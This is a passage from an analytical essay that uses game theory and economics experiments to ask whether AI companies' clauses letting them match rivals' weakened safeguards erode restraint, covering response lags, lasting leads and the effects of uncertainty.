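Yudkowsky's complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that clauses erode restraint. If companies always abandon burdensome promises, an escape clause weakens their restraint very little. The clause can do harm only if the earlier promises restrained the companies to some extent. Mowshowitz thinks they did, because Anthropic had treated breaking them as a serious matter, and he believes this had been very good for safety and for getting others to adopt policies.

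### The reputational cost of going first

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny and possibly regulation if it had broken its old promise to pause and released a model without adequate safeguards. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and defends the release anyway. Mowshowitz likewise says that companies had reason to keep their commitments because people got angry when a company broke one.

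A relaxation clause gives the first company to drop its safeguards less of an excuse than this objection suggests. OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has gone without comparable safeguards, so a company with the same clause would break its own policy if it moved first. Anthropic's old footnote gave more of an excuse, since Anthropic could act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. A joining clause gives the most, because a company with no duty to delay breaks no promise by going ahead. The objection is therefore stronger against Anthropic's current policy than against OpenAI's. A later section works out how much a small change in the payoff from defecting first can matter.

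Critics may be giving companies a reason to adopt these clauses. One reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If the public is hardest on companies that promise a lot and fall short, a company can best protect its reputation by promising little. Oliver Habryka, another critic, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for breaking its promises.

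An experiment in Israeli day-care centers shows how explicit terms can weaken an unspoken obligation. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied what happened when centers began to fine late parents. An earlier draft reports that they counted late parents for four weeks before the fine, which then applied for twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly after the fine began, and it did not fall again after the centers removed the fine.

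Gneezy and Rustichini argue that people usually add penalties to an incomplete contract, one that leaves some consequences unstated, and that a penalty can change what people know about the contract. Parents who had wondered how the center would react to lateness learned that it would charge a fine. A matching clause might have a similar effect. A company that had not known how much outrage to expect for weakening its safeguards would now have a list of conditions, and if it met them, it could present the decision as responsible. If companies respond as the parents did, deleting the clause later would not restore their old reluctance.

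But the comparison is loose, because parents could pay to be late whatever other parents did, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival misbehaves. A company that weakens its safeguards must also answer to its employees and regulators, and a small payment won't satisfy them. The study is good evidence that explicit terms can backfire, but it gives no reason to think that a matching clause usually would.

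### What companies expect of each other

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The grammar of society*, argues that norms consist partly of "a cluster of self-fulfilling expectations". Under the right conditions, people follow a norm if they believe enough others do. Because their preference for following it is conditional on that belief, compliance can fall dramatically when expectations change, even if nobody has changed their mind about what is right.

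Bicchieri distinguishes between what people expect others to do and what they believe others think ought to be done. Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, tested both expectations in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They gave the dictators reasons to expect either selfishness or fairness from other dictators. When the two expectations conflicted, what dictators expected others to do significantly predicted their choices, while what they thought others considered right had no significant effect.

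Anthropic's current policy creates a similar conflict. Anthropic recommends demanding measures for the whole industry but admits that it cannot guarantee all of them on its own. If executives respond as the dictators did, the admission will affect them more than the recommendation.

Rivals and the public may also miss the clause's conditions. Near the start of their article, Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This summary omits the rival's lack of safeguards and the clause's other conditions. They quoted OpenAI's wording about comparable safeguards later in the article, but many readers probably remember only the simpler version. A norm could weaken because people think a clause permits more than it does.

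Still, the dictators were not competing with each other, and their expectations were about what other people actually gave. A clause only describes what a company might do in certain circumstances. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy, as Williams and Freund point out, so a rival watching its conduct would have seen no drop. This research therefore suggests that relaxing safeguards would do more damage than a clause that nobody has used.

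### Matching that falls a little short

Even people who sincerely want to match others may lower the standard if they do slightly less than they see others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested this with 44 students in Zurich, split into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token contributed paid every member 0.4, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

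Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. A random draw then decided which one member's table would count in each group, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Twenty-two students, half the total, gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and only about 12% of the entries in the 22 students' tables were above the others' average. Another thirteen students gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Most of the rest matched the others fairly closely up to about 10 tokens and then gave less. Fischbacher and colleagues called the main pattern "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias" and predicted that it would make contributions spiral downwards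 in repeated play.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) tested the prediction with 140 students. The students' tables were similar, with 55% giving more when others gave more and 23% giving nothing. The students then played ten rounds in groups that changed each round, and contributions fell in all six sessions.

In their tables, students offered on average about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave. If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, an average of 8 tokens would fall to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8 and 2.1, and eventually settle near 1.7. The real decline was slower, partly because students gave more in play than their tables predicted. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed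 at about their starting level. They concluded that imperfect matching was enough to cause the decline, even without anyone who always gave nothing.

As written, the companies' clauses have the opposite bias. A company that accurately applied OpenAI's clause or Anthropic's joining clause would never let its safeguards fall below those of the rival it was copying.

However, each company judges its rival's safeguards for itself. Suppose A and B are both at 8 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10 for how protective safeguards are, and both have the same clause as OpenAI, but each underrates the other by two points. A judges B to be at 6, decides that this is not comparable, and lowers its own safeguards to 7. B then judges A to be at 5 and lowers its own safeguards too, and the pattern repeats.

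| Company that moves | Rival's real score | Rival's score as judged | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |

At each step, the company that moves believes it is still one point more careful than its rival, but it is actually one point less careful. The rule that OpenAI adopted to prevent a race to the bottom fails here even though neither company lies. It would hold if each company underrated the other by only one point, because A would then judge B to be at 7 and have to stay at 8. OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously and to avoid meaningfully increasing the risk could also stop the slide, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

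Some defenders of Anthropic's rewrite acknowledge this temptation. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and then used the old footnote to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They used this as an argument for replacing the footnote, but it applies equally to OpenAI's clause.

Companies can also choose convenient definitions without a matching clause. In the same week that OpenAI published its new framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn quote Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticized companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" in this way. With a matching clause, a company can also define its rival's conduct to suit itself.

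The percentages from Zurich are probably a poor guide to how many companies would match their rivals. The students were anonymous and would not interact again, and Fischbacher and colleagues predicted widespread free riding only under anonymous conditions. AI companies know who their rivals are and will meet them again. But the students knew exactly how many tokens others had given, so they could not interpret the facts in their own favor. Companies must compare security measures and tests they can only partly see, so their matching could be more biased than the students'.

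### Whether the clauses spread by imitation

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had a much narrower exception than the later footnote. According to Williams and Freund, it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic adopted the footnote's terms in the second version, from October 2024.

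OpenAI's clause followed about six months later. The timing is consistent with imitation but does not prove it. OpenAI justified its clause on the grounds that its own models would add little risk, and Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite by a collective action problem. Neither gave the other's clause as its reason. Both companies were under similar competitive pressure and may have drawn on the same earlier proposal. When METR, an organization that tests AI models, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that developers leave themselves room to continue if others were scaling dangerously, provided they said so openly.

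There is better evidence that companies copy each other's policies in general. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and say many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. They fear these companies will now use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the Risk Reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced to compensate. They do not name a company that has done so. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in 2026, but reportedly for a different reason.

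A company could copy the clause's permission and leave out its conditions, which would do more harm than copying the whole clause. Someone looking for imitation would therefore check whether a company cited a rival's clause when it weakened its policy, and whether its own conditions were looser than the rival's.

### How defenders reply

Defenders point out that companies could always revise these policies, so companies that add a clause are being honest about an option they already had. Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and thought that openly breaking a commitment now showed more integrity than silently breaking it later.

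But a promise still gives people a reason to rely on it, even if the company can revise it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the whole point of a commitment is that others can count on it when conditions are unfavorable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the company had meant its voluntary policies to make similar rules easier to pass into law. He agreed that its early statements had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgment.

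This exchange supports another reply, that an absolute promise does more harm than a conditional one if the company is going to break it anyway, because other people plan around it and breaking it discredits later promises. Williams and Freund preferred the rewrite to the two alternatives they saw, pausing and falling behind or keeping the commitment and using the exception. The strength of this reply depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but someone who gave it a reasonable chance would see the rewrite as a larger loss.

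Some people also doubt that any cooperation was left to erode. The researcher davidad wrote that voluntary commitments had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed at least part of his argument and said the company had misjudged how the environment would develop. I.M.J. McInnis, another commentator in Mowshowitz's collection, objected that the companies are partly responsible for political will because they influence what the public thinks is possible. If Bicchieri is right about self-fulfilling expectations, a leading developer makes coordination somewhat less likely by calling it hopeless.

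OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any relaxation of its safeguards under the clause, which answers part of the worry about excuses. It cannot weaken them quietly, and outsiders can check its account of what the rival did. Anthropic's current policy may not lead to any such announcement. Chris Painter of METR feared that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single event that raises the alarm. But if OpenAI made an announcement, every other company would also learn that a major developer had lowered its safeguards. Bicchieri and Xiao's results suggest that this news could influence them more than any statement of regret that came with it.

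Finally, Anthropic's commitment to general upleveling encourages it to copy rivals' improvements when it can do so at comparable or lower cost. Williams and Freund think this supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to promise the same. The commitment could raise standards wherever good protections are cheap. But a company under competitive pressure is more likely to drop expensive protections, and because of the cost limit, the commitment doesn't require Anthropic to copy a rival that spends much more to keep them.

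## How fast rivals can respond and how long a lead lasts

The first company to drop its safeguards gains an advantage for as long as it races alone, and it may keep some of that advantage after its rival joins in. People who think matching works expect both gains to be small. The worked game shows how small they have to be for matching to work.

### The response lag

So far the response lag, λ, has been 0.25, or three months of a one-year contest. For any λ, a company that races against a matching rival gets 5λ + 1(1 − λ) = 1 + 4λ, and the rival gets 1 − λ. Joint restraint still gives each company 3, so it is an equilibrium only if 1 + 4λ ≤ 3, or λ ≤ (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

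Restraint is risk-dominant under a stricter condition, that λ is below (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. Only then does a company lose more by racing against a matching rival, which lowers its payoff by 2 − 4λ, than by matching a racer instead of racing from the start, which lowers it by λ.

| Response lag (λ) | Lag in a one-year contest | Payoff from racing first | Payoff from matching a racer | Belief threshold |
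|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2 months | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 3 months | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 4.8 months | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 5.4 months | 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 6 months | 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 7.2 months | 3.4 | 0.40 | None |

Between 0.4 and 0.5, neither company wants to race if it is sure the other will hold back, but each needs to be very sure. At 0.45, a company gains only 0.2 by holding back if its rival does too, and loses 0.45 if its rival races. This is the pessimists' stag hunt, and it covers a range of only about five weeks. Restraint is the safer choice if rivals respond faster than this, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma if they respond more slowly.

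Since λ is a share of the contest, it also depends on how long the contest lasts. If a rival takes three months to respond, λ is 0.125 in a two-year contest and 0.5 in a six-month one.

### A lead that outlasts the response

Now suppose the first racer stays ahead after its rival has matched it. Joint racing would otherwise give each a payoff of 1, but the lasting lead shifts an amount w from the matcher to the first racer. For the rest of the contest, the first racer gets 1 + w and the matcher gets 1 − w. The first racer therefore gets three quarters of the total if w is 0.5, and all of it if w is 1.

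With λ back at 0.25, racing first pays 2 + 0.75w and matching a racer pays 0.75 − 0.75w.

| Lasting lead (w) | Payoff from racing first | Payoff from matching a racer | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 2.19 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 2.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.33 | 3.00 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

Restraint is risk-dominant when w is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 1.33, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing is the safer choice. Above that, restraint is no longer an equilibrium. A lasting lead widens the middle range, where pessimists would race, more than a slow response does, because it increases both the reward for betrayal and the harm to the victim.

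The upper part of that range is less reliable than it looks in the table. When w is above 1, a company that has fallen behind gets less than 0 by joining the race, so it does better to stay restrained, and its threat to race is no longer credible. Matching therefore deters no one when w is above 1 if the companies can reconsider along the way.

Economists studying when firms adopt new technology met the same problem. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that if the gain from moving first is small enough, two firms can both wait until the late date that suits them best, with neither wanting to move sooner. If the gain is large, each firm tries to move just before the other, which in a two-firm market pushes adoption earlier until the leader does no better than the follower. Two AI companies in that position would give up their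 restraint, and neither would gain an advantage.

The size of w depends on whether the company behind can retake the lead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can drive rivals out of a race under some conditions, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. The length of a lead therefore doesn't determine w on its own, and a lead of a few weeks could make w very large or close to zero.

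### Experiments on reaction time

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested whether faster responses make people cooperate. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. Some could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and saw at once what the other player was doing. Others could switch only at eight fixed points, or had to make a single choice for the whole minute.

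Once the students had some practice, the median pair cooperated 89% of the time when they could switch freely, 25% of the time with eight moves, and never with one. With free switching, the median rate was above 80% for all four sets of payoffs. With eight moves, the median ranged from 75% for the easiest payoffs to zero for the two sets in which joint defection paid nearly as well as joint cooperation.

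In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of moves from two to 60 and kept the payoffs fixed. On the scale of the worked game, those payoffs were 5.4, 3, 1.2 and 0, very close to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the lag shrank, but with four moves, a lag of 0.25, it never became common.

This casts doubt on the worked game, in which a lag of 0.25 leaves restraint comfortably risk-dominant. But the students knew when the minute would end and could put off defecting until it was too late to respond, whereas each company in the table has to pick a plan at the start.

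In theory, cooperation should have unraveled from the last second back to the first. Friedman and Oprea attribute its survival to quick responses, which leave a player little to gain by moving first. In the worked game, a company that plans to hold back until the very end earns at most 3λ less than it would from its best possible reply. It misses a gain of 2λ from betraying its rival and loses λ while its rival races alone. If λ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.03. A company that starts racing far too early loses 2 for every unit of time it could have spent in joint restraint. Players who don't mind a very small loss will therefore wait.

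From this reasoning, and some strong assumptions about how players choose when to defect, they derived a formula for the median share of time spent in joint cooperation:

1 − √2 × λ × T / (R − P).

The formula, which assumes that the betrayed player gets 0, closely fitted most of Friedman and Oprea's data. For the worked game it becomes 1 − 3.54λ. In a one-year contest, that gives 93% if companies respond within a week, 71% within a month, 41% within two months and 12% within three, though their own analysis suggests the true prediction for three months is arguably zero. These figures suggest that a limit of 0.4 is far too generous when both sides know when the contest will end, but they come from students playing for a few cents a point and aren't forecasts for companies.

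Quick responses also helped players recover from a betrayal. When a player stopped cooperating before the last ten seconds, the pair resumed cooperation 85% of the time, usually because the defector gave in. The median response took 0.6 seconds, about 1% of the game.

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when players don't know when a game will end. Pairs in Bologna played games in which they could switch their choice about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds.

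| Length | Average cooperation, known end | Average cooperation, random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

Ending the games at a random time made almost no difference to cooperation in long games and reduced it in short ones, even though a random end leaves no last moment at which to defect safely. Bigoni and colleagues think this happened because random lengths made it harder to learn which strategies worked best. When the end was known, players made their final defection later as they gained experience, whereas in games with slow, separate rounds people usually make it earlier.

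So not knowing when the decisive AI system will arrive may encourage restraint less than the theory of repeated games implies. Each participant in Bologna also played 23 games, and the Santa Cruz results come from games after the twelfth, whereas AI companies may have only one contest and no chance to practice.

### How long a real response would take

A company can't respond until it learns what its rival has done. A rival might skip safeguards while training a model, use the model internally, and release it much later or never. Once the company finds out, it has to confirm what happened, get approval to change its own safeguards, and then catch up. It may be able to release a finished model at once, or it may have to train one.

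The concealed period can last months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, the testing organization, found three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. The oldest had therefore existed for at least three months. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to a Dario Amodei post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Neither case involved dropping safeguards, but a rival that did drop them could hide it for just as long.

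Confirmation is slow even when the company being examined helps. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, with internal data and staff interviews, none of which a rival would get. The Tech Trenches commentary notes that when Anthropic announced a delay to a training run in November, nobody outside the company could check the original date or the new one.

There is little public evidence on approval. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed Anthropic's first safety policy within a few months. They were responding to a published document, so they had nothing to investigate.

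The table gives rough estimates for two kinds of breach. Only the concealment and confirmation times in the last column have much evidence behind them, and the rest are guesses.

| Step | Rival sells a model without safeguards | Rival drops safeguards in training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | None | 4 months |
| Confirmation | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| Approval | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
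| Response | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Total | 2 months | 9 months |
| λ in a one-year contest | 0.17 | 0.75 |

On these numbers, matching could deter a company from selling an unprotected model but not from skipping safeguards in private. This gap is serious because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before anyone releases it.

A written clause can speed up only the approval. To cut the lag from 0.6 to 0.25 years, as in the earlier example, the clause would have to save more than four months of internal deliberation. That seems a lot for companies that can release a new model within weeks of a rival's, which suggests that the clause itself changes little.

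Observers inside the companies could save more time. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. If evaluators cut concealment and confirmation in the last column to two weeks each, the total would fall to three and a half months, or a λ of 0.29. But the evaluators would have to be free to tell rivals what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give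 others a roadmap for going faster. Some of the information that would let rivals respond sooner would also help them catch up, so a leader has two reasons to withhold it.

### How long leads have lasted

In November 2026, Amodei said that American companies seldom trail one another by more than a few months and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a substantial concession, so he had some reason to make leads sound short.

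Public test results support his view. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index and lists the models that set new records. Among models that do not reason at length before answering, an OpenAI model held the record in May 2024. Anthropic took it in June, Google in September, Anthropic again in October, Google in December and OpenAI in late February 2025. The record passed to a different company five times in nine and a half months, and the longest any company held it was about three months. Some of these changes may be noise, since the margins were small and Epoch's error ranges overlap. The dates are also release dates, so a company could have been ahead for longer with an unreleased model.

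Suppose the first racer is still three months ahead when its rival matches it, which leaves nine months of the contest in the worked game, and loses the lead three months later. It would then be ahead for a third of the remaining time. Even if it took everything while ahead, w would average only 0.33, and if it took three quarters, w would average 0.17. Both are below 0.5, so the record of leapfrogging supports the optimists. A lead of nine months or more, which Amodei thinks is possible over Chinese developers, could last to the end of the contest and bring w close to 1.

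Customers may stay with the first company even after a rival has a better model. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic could arguably have seized the moment that went to ChatGPT, and that releasing later "had real commercial consequences," though he didn't quantify them. For commercial advantage alone to bring w to 0.5, the first company would have to keep three quarters of the market's value for the rest of the contest. One example from the start of a new market is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to treat 0.33 as an upper limit.

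### Whether AI-assisted research makes leads grow

The record of short leads may be out of date if AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains how this recursive self-improvement would compound. A company hands more of its research to its best model, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, which speeds up the one after that.

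METR's assessment is the best outside evidence that something like this has begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though that share is also very uncertain.

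A leader does not automatically become harder to catch when its research speeds up. Suppose B is three months behind A when A reaches the level at which AI doubles the speed of research. Over the next three months, A makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace, while B makes three and reaches the level A started from. A's lead in capability has grown from three months' worth of progress to six. But B now moves just as fast and will reach A's current level in another three months, so it is still three months behind.

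So w grows only if the advantage depends on the gap in capability, as it might in cyberattack and defense. If w starts at 0.33 and rises in proportion to that gap, METR's range gives the following values.

| Speed-up in research | Lasting lead (w) | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 times | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.80 |

METR's central estimate would be enough to make racing the safer choice, but its lowest would not. If w started at 0.17 instead, it would reach 0.5 only at the top of METR's range. If rivals get the same speed-up at the same time, no company's lead has to grow in calendar time, and Amodei has written that AI is starting to speed up its own development across the industry. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

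If the speed-up compounds, w could rise well above 1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

There are good reasons to doubt that the loop already sustains itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants, and that work done entirely by AI does not yet drive progress. Employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A large gain in one person's productivity can also produce a much smaller gain for the company. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, doing everything else instantly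 only doubles its speed. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's report, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's findings weaken his case, because he did not have the results of Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

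Progress has also sped up before without any such loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The five changes of leader described above all came after that date. Leads can therefore still be very short when the pace nearly doubles, at least if the methods behind the speedup spread quickly. Methods that a company keeps secret, or that depend on an internal model nobody else can use, may spread more slowly.

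For now, w seems more likely to be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7 than above 1, and the point at which racing becomes the safer choice falls within that range.

Faster research can undermine restraint even if no lead lasts. If it shortens a one-year contest to six months and a response still takes three months, λ rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Restraint is then no longer an equilibrium if there is any lasting lead. Companies could respond faster too, but AI does little to speed up a board's approval or an investigation of an uncooperative rival.

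Anthropic's joining clause can take effect once AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The clause would therefore begin to apply just as the contest was getting shorter and a head start more valuable.

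## How small doubts about rivals decide the outcome

The tables so far assume that A and B know all the payoffs, including the size of the lasting lead. Real companies estimate the payoffs separately, and their estimates differ a little. Small differences can matter a lot, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A may be convinced that joint restraint is in its interest, but it will hold back only if it expects B to. The same is true of B, so A has to consider what B thinks A will do, what B thinks A thinks B will do, and so on. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two companies can both prefer joint restraint, and each know that the other does, without those preferences being common knowledge.

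### A chain of confirmations

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied two players who face one of two coordination games, when only one of them learns which. They confirm the news to each other by messages that sometimes get lost. Rubinstein found that even if a very long list of statements like "A knows that B knows that A knows" is true, the players are in a very different position from players with common knowledge.

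The problem can easily arise in the worked game with a lasting lead of w = 1, where a company must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Suppose A is testing a training method that might give a decisive advantage to whoever skips safeguards. If the method works, racing is best whatever the other company does. If it fails, the companies are in the stag hunt. The two results are equally likely before the tests. If the method fails, A's computer automatically sends B a message saying so, B's computer sends a confirmation, A's confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost.

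1. If B hears nothing, it is about 91% sure that the method works and that A will race. So B races.
2. If A sends the news and gets no reply, either the news or B's reply went astray. The news is slightly more likely to be what went astray, at 53%, and B is then racing. A can be at most 47% sure that B is holding back, so A races.
3. If B gets the news, confirms it and hears nothing more, it is 53% sure that its confirmation went astray. A is then racing for the reason in step 2, so B races as well.

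The same reasoning applies to every later message. After fifty confirmations, both companies know that they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows, but they still race. More reliable messages barely help, because even with a 1% failure rate the 53% only falls to just over 50%. A lower belief threshold would help. In the basic game without a lasting lead, a company needs to be only 20% sure of its rival, so 47% is enough.

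*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, found that the failure persists with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who hold public meetings, as long as they never all meet together. Changing who informs whom can prevent the failure. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate if messages rarely fail. In the example above, messages can fail up to 20% of the time, because a company that gets the mediator's message only has to be 80% sure that its rival got it too. This is another argument for outside evaluators who report to every company at once.

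### How doubt spreads from the extreme cases

Companies seldom exchange fifty confirmations, but they often have slightly different estimates of the same thing. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied the effects of such differences in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error.

Let θ (theta) be the penalty for being first to drop safeguards, such as angry customers or a government investigation. A company incurs θ if it races from the start, even if its rival does too, but not if it drops its safeguards only in response to its rival. θ is negative if going first brings an extra reward. With the usual three-month response, A's payoffs are as follows.

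| | B matches | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A matches** | 3 | 0.75 − 0.75w |
| **A races** | 2 + 0.75w − θ | 1 − θ |

With w = 1 again, A gains θ + 0.25 by matching instead of racing if B matches, and θ − 1 if B races. So A should match whatever B does when θ is above 1, and race whatever B does when θ is below −0.25. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, and if θ were common knowledge, joint matching and joint racing would both be equilibria.

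Now suppose each company has its own estimate of θ, and that estimate is within 0.1 of the true value about two thirds of the time. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through a similar example from Carlsson and van Damme, and the same steps apply here.

A company whose estimate is below −0.25 will race. Suppose A's estimate is slightly higher, at −0.2. A would hold back if it were at least 96% sure that B would too. But A puts the chance that B's estimate is below −0.25 at 36%, so it can be at most 64% sure that B will hold back. A therefore races at −0.2 too. B can work this out, which gives B a reason to race at even higher estimates. At the other end, a company whose estimate is above 1 will hold back, which makes restraint safe for a rival whose estimate is slightly below 1.

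| Round of reasoning | Race if the estimate is below | Hold back if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two limits meet at 0.375, the only cutoff left. A company whose estimate is exactly 0.375 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a 50% chance that the rival will hold back. At those odds, holding back and racing have the same expected payoff. A company with an estimate of 0, which thinks it would lose nothing by going first, already races after three rounds.

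Smaller errors don't move the cutoff, though it takes more rounds to reach it. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, in games with two players and two choices, this reasoning leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. The extreme cases only have to be possible, even if the companies are nowhere near one.

Few executives reason through many rounds of this, but Morris and Shin show that a much cruder rule gives the same answer. A company estimates θ, assumes that every share of rivals holding back, from none to all, is equally likely, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

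With errors this large, one company sometimes holds back while the other races. If θ is 0.1 above the cutoff, each company has an 84% chance of holding back. Both hold back 71% of the time, both race about 3% of the time, and only one holds back the remaining 27% or so of the time.

### How far a clause has to lower the cost of going first

Without a lasting lead, racing is best whatever the rival does only if θ is below −1, and restraint is best whatever the rival does if θ is above 0.25. The cutoff is halfway between these two values, at −0.375. With a lasting lead of w, the cutoff is −0.375 + 0.75w.

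A matching clause could lower θ by giving a company an excuse for dropping its safeguards. The last column shows how far θ would have to fall from 0.5 before both companies switched from restraint to racing. The starting value is only an illustration, equal to a quarter of the difference between joint restraint and joint racing.

| Lasting lead (w) | Restraint is an equilibrium under common knowledge if θ is above | Companies hold back despite small doubts if θ is above | Fall in θ from 0.5 that tips the outcome |
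|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | −0.81 | −0.19 | 0.69 |
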